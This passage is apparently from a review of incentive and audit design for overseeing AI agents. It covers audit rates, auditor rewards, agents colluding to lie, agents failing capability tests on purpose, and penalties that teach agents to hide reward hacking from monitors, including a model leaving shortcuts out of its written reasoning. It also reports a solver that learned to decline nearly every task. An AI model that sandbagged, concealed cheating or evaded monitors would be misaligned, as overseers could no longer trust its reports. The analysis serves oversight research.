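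Partial knowledge of the audit schedule also helps the agent. Suppose the audit rate is 5 percent in weeks when the cluster is busy and 35 percent in quiet weeks, and the two are equally common. At the average rate of 20 percent, a fine of 400 hours cancels the expected gain from a lie worth 100 hours. But in a busy week, the same lie still gains the agent an average of 75 hours. If the agent can tell the weeks apart, the scheduler has to set the fine for the lowest audit rate, which raises it to 1,900 hours. The scheduler would do better to keep the rate constant and choose which proposals to audit only after the agents have submitted them.

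*Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* considers a related arrangement, in which the principal hides from an AI system whether a task is real or a test. A misaligned agent that can't tell may sometimes reveal itself, or it may behave as the principal wants in case the task is real. The arrangement fails if the agent can recognise tests. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, cheated far less when the prompt identified its environment as a benchmark.

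### Whether the auditor has a reason to audit

A scheduler can commit to an audit rate by writing it into its code. If a person or another model decides when to audit, the rate depends on what the auditor gains from it. Agarwal and colleagues analyse a game between a solver, which produces answers, and an auditor, which decides whether to send them for a thorough check. Suppose the solver gets an extra reward Ω for a misaligned answer, such as a persuasive but wrong one, and loses D if the auditor catches it. In equilibrium,

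- audit rate = Ω/D
- share of aligned answers = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit)/(reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm)

Suppose the solver gains Ω = 1 from misconduct and loses D = 5 if caught, while the auditor has a reward of 10 for a catch, an audit cost of 1 and a penalty of 2 for a false alarm. The auditor then checks 20 percent of answers, and 75 percent of answers are aligned. If the developer doubles D to 10, the audit rate falls to 10 percent, but the aligned share stays at 75 percent. The harsher penalty makes misconduct rarer at first, so audits catch less and the auditor does fewer of them, until misconduct becomes worthwhile again. Doubling the auditor's reward for a catch raises the aligned share to 86 percent, so rewarding an honest auditor can do more to increase alignment than punishing the solver.

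This equilibrium is unstable, so training may not settle there. Agarwal and colleagues therefore keep changing the rewards. They train the solver and auditor for a while under one set of rewards, then freeze both and measure the outcomes. A third program uses the results to choose the next rewards. In their small example, a correct answer that the auditor leaves alone is worth 1 to the developer, a caught mistake 0.5, an abstention 0.1, a false alarm −0.3 and a missed mistake −1.

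In programming tests with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this method reduced hallucinations by up to 52 percent compared with the best alternatives. On a separate benchmark, hallucinations were 32 percent lower than under a fixed reward. When the researchers trained only the solver, it learned to decline almost every task. One of Wang and colleagues' models similarly stopped answering factual questions.

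Programming suits this approach because tests can show whether code works. A LessWrong discussion of the research, *alignment as equilibrium design*, raises the objection that wanting good behaviour "even when we can't check it" is a different problem. The result then depends on whether what a model learns under audit carries over to unaudited work.

Even a willing auditor can run out of time. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) warn in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* that partial investment in AI monitoring can produce congestion instead of deterrence. When people have to review what the AI flags, its false alarms matter as much as its ability to detect violations. Suppose reviewers can check 20 proposals a week. If a monitor flags ten false proposals and ten honest ones, they can catch all ten false ones. If a more sensitive monitor flags 15 false proposals and 85 honest ones,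 reviewers who pick 20 at random will catch only three false ones on average.

When audits are limited, lying can also benefit a group of agents even if it would not benefit one agent alone. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, model resource allocation as a game in which the principal commits to an audit policy before several agents choose what to report. Suppose the scheduler can audit two of ten proposals and always picks false ones first. With a penalty of 300 hours, a single liar is certain to lose. But if all ten agents lie, each faces a 20 percent chance of an audit and gains 20 hours on average. It is therefore stable for all the agents to be honest or for all of them to lie, and agents that can communicate may settle on lying. With a penalty above 400 hours, liars would lose on average even if all ten lied.

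### When the designer does not know what an agent can do

Becker's formula requires the developer to know what an agent gains by lying, which depends partly on the agent's abilities. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, ask what a designer can do without knowing an agent's abilities or aims. They assume that an agent can hide an ability, for example by failing a test on purpose, but can't fake one it lacks.

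Suppose the designer tests an agent before deciding what the agent may do. If more capable agents have aims closer to the designer's, the designer can give high scorers more freedom. Capable agents then have no reason to hide their ability, and less capable ones can't imitate them. In the model, the designer does as well as if it had known everything from the start.

If more capable agents have aims further from the designer's, the designer would want to restrict them more. But those agents would then deliberately do badly on the test to avoid the restrictions. Testing becomes useless, and the designer can do no better than give every agent the same permissions.

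Suppose the scheduler audits half the proposals from agents that score well on a persuasion test and 5 percent of the others. An agent caught lying forfeits what it gained and is fined 400 hours. By telling a lie worth 100 hours, a high scorer would lose 150 hours on average, while a low scorer would gain 75. A persuasive agent that planned to lie would therefore fail the test on purpose.

Bergemann and colleagues are more optimistic about groups of agents. In one example, a designer who scores agents on their reports about each other can bring about any outcome, provided the agents' beliefs about one another differ enough. This result assumes that the designer loses nothing by giving rewards and that rewards have no upper limit. That may not hold in training, where Wang and colleagues found that a fine of 50 worked worse than a fine of 5. Bergemann and colleagues offer the result as a benchmark,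 and their paper is preliminary theory in deliberately simple settings.

### When a penalty teaches concealment

The main danger of penalties is that they may teach an agent to hide its misconduct. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, models an agent that can work honestly, cheat openly or cheat in a way that its monitor detects less often. Under a penalty, hiding pays better than cheating openly when

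- (1 + φ)(d<sub>O</sub> − d<sub>K</sub>) > c

where φ is the fine, d<sub>O</sub> and d<sub>K</sub> are the chances of detecting open and concealed cheating, and c is the cost of concealment. The fine and the cost are both multiples of the reward.

Suppose an agent can't do a task honestly, but a false claim that goes undetected would earn it 100 GPU-hours. The monitor catches 60 percent of open false claims and 20 percent of concealed ones, and concealing a claim uses 50 GPU-hours.

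| Fine (GPU-hours) | Average gain from open cheating | Average gain from concealed cheating | What pays best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 30 | Open cheating |
| 100 | −20 | 10 | Concealed cheating |
| 200 | −80 | −10 | Honesty |

The agent gains most by lying and concealing the lie when the fine is between 25 and 150 hours. A developer who introduced a fine of 100 hours would see the monitor catch 20 percent of claims instead of 60 percent, even though the agent still lied every time. A fine above 150 hours would stop the lying if the monitor never flagged honest agents. If it flagged 10 percent of them, the fine would have to exceed 300 hours. If it flagged them as often as it caught concealed lies, no fine would stop the lying.

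A penalty can restore honest work on tasks the agent is confident it can solve. In one of Hochberg's examples, the agent conceals its cheating once it thinks there is more than an 8 percent chance that the task is impossible. Penalties therefore work worst on hard tasks, where agents already have the most to gain from influence.

Concealment can be especially easy when the monitor reads a model's written reasoning, because the model may only have to leave something out. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example. To estimate what happens when training puts pressure on a model's written reasoning, Google analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

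Over the same run, terms related to such shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more common. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, the model mentioned 89 and did not mention 11. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, to 126, the model would have mentioned 80 and not mentioned 46 by the end. A monitor that relied on the written reasoning would have reported an improvement. In a comparable run after Google removed the reasoning from view, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the omissions, although the increase comes from a single small run.

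Hochberg found that stronger penalties went with fewer large failures in coding models. He reanalysed 266 training runs in which the models lost reward when a probe, a tool that reads a model's internal activity, detected signs of deception. For each run, he compared how often the model's code passed a test the model could see with how often it passed all the tests, including hidden ones. The gap exceeded 30 percentage points in 21 of 29 runs without a penalty, but in only 13 of 90 runs with the strongest penalty. However, the probe's scores were a poor guide to which models had improved. Of the 119 runs with low deception scores, 75 still had gaps of more than 10 points.

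According to Hochberg, OpenAI leaves the training reward unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag an answer, because a penalty might train the model to hide its misbehaviour. However, this means that cheating which earned a reward keeps earning it. Fixing the test that allowed the cheating is better, because the cheating then earns nothing even if no one detects it, but developers can fix only the flaws they know about.

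A developer could also reward an agent for admitting that it can't do a task. In the example with a fine of 100 hours, concealed cheating gains 10 hours on average, so the reward for an honest admission would have to exceed that. The developer would also have to check some admissions, because agents could claim that difficult but solvable tasks were impossible. When Hochberg simulated a single neural network that learned from all its tasks together, admissions often failed to replace concealed cheating if the reward was introduced at the same time as the penalty. Rewarding admissions from the start of training solved this in nearly all runs.

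In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) confine what a model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which they remove after training. In their experiments, this also prevented some cheating that their monitors could not detect, while the model still learned the intended task. They tested only small models and simple monitors.

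A developer can look for concealment with a second monitor that isn't used in training. Suppose the training monitor catches 20 percent of concealed cheating and the independent one catches 60 percent, and they are otherwise equally accurate. If the independent monitor flags 8 percentage points more of the agent's work, then about 20 percent of the agent's work involves concealed cheating. But if both monitors have the same blind spots, they will flag the same amount of work however much the agent hides.
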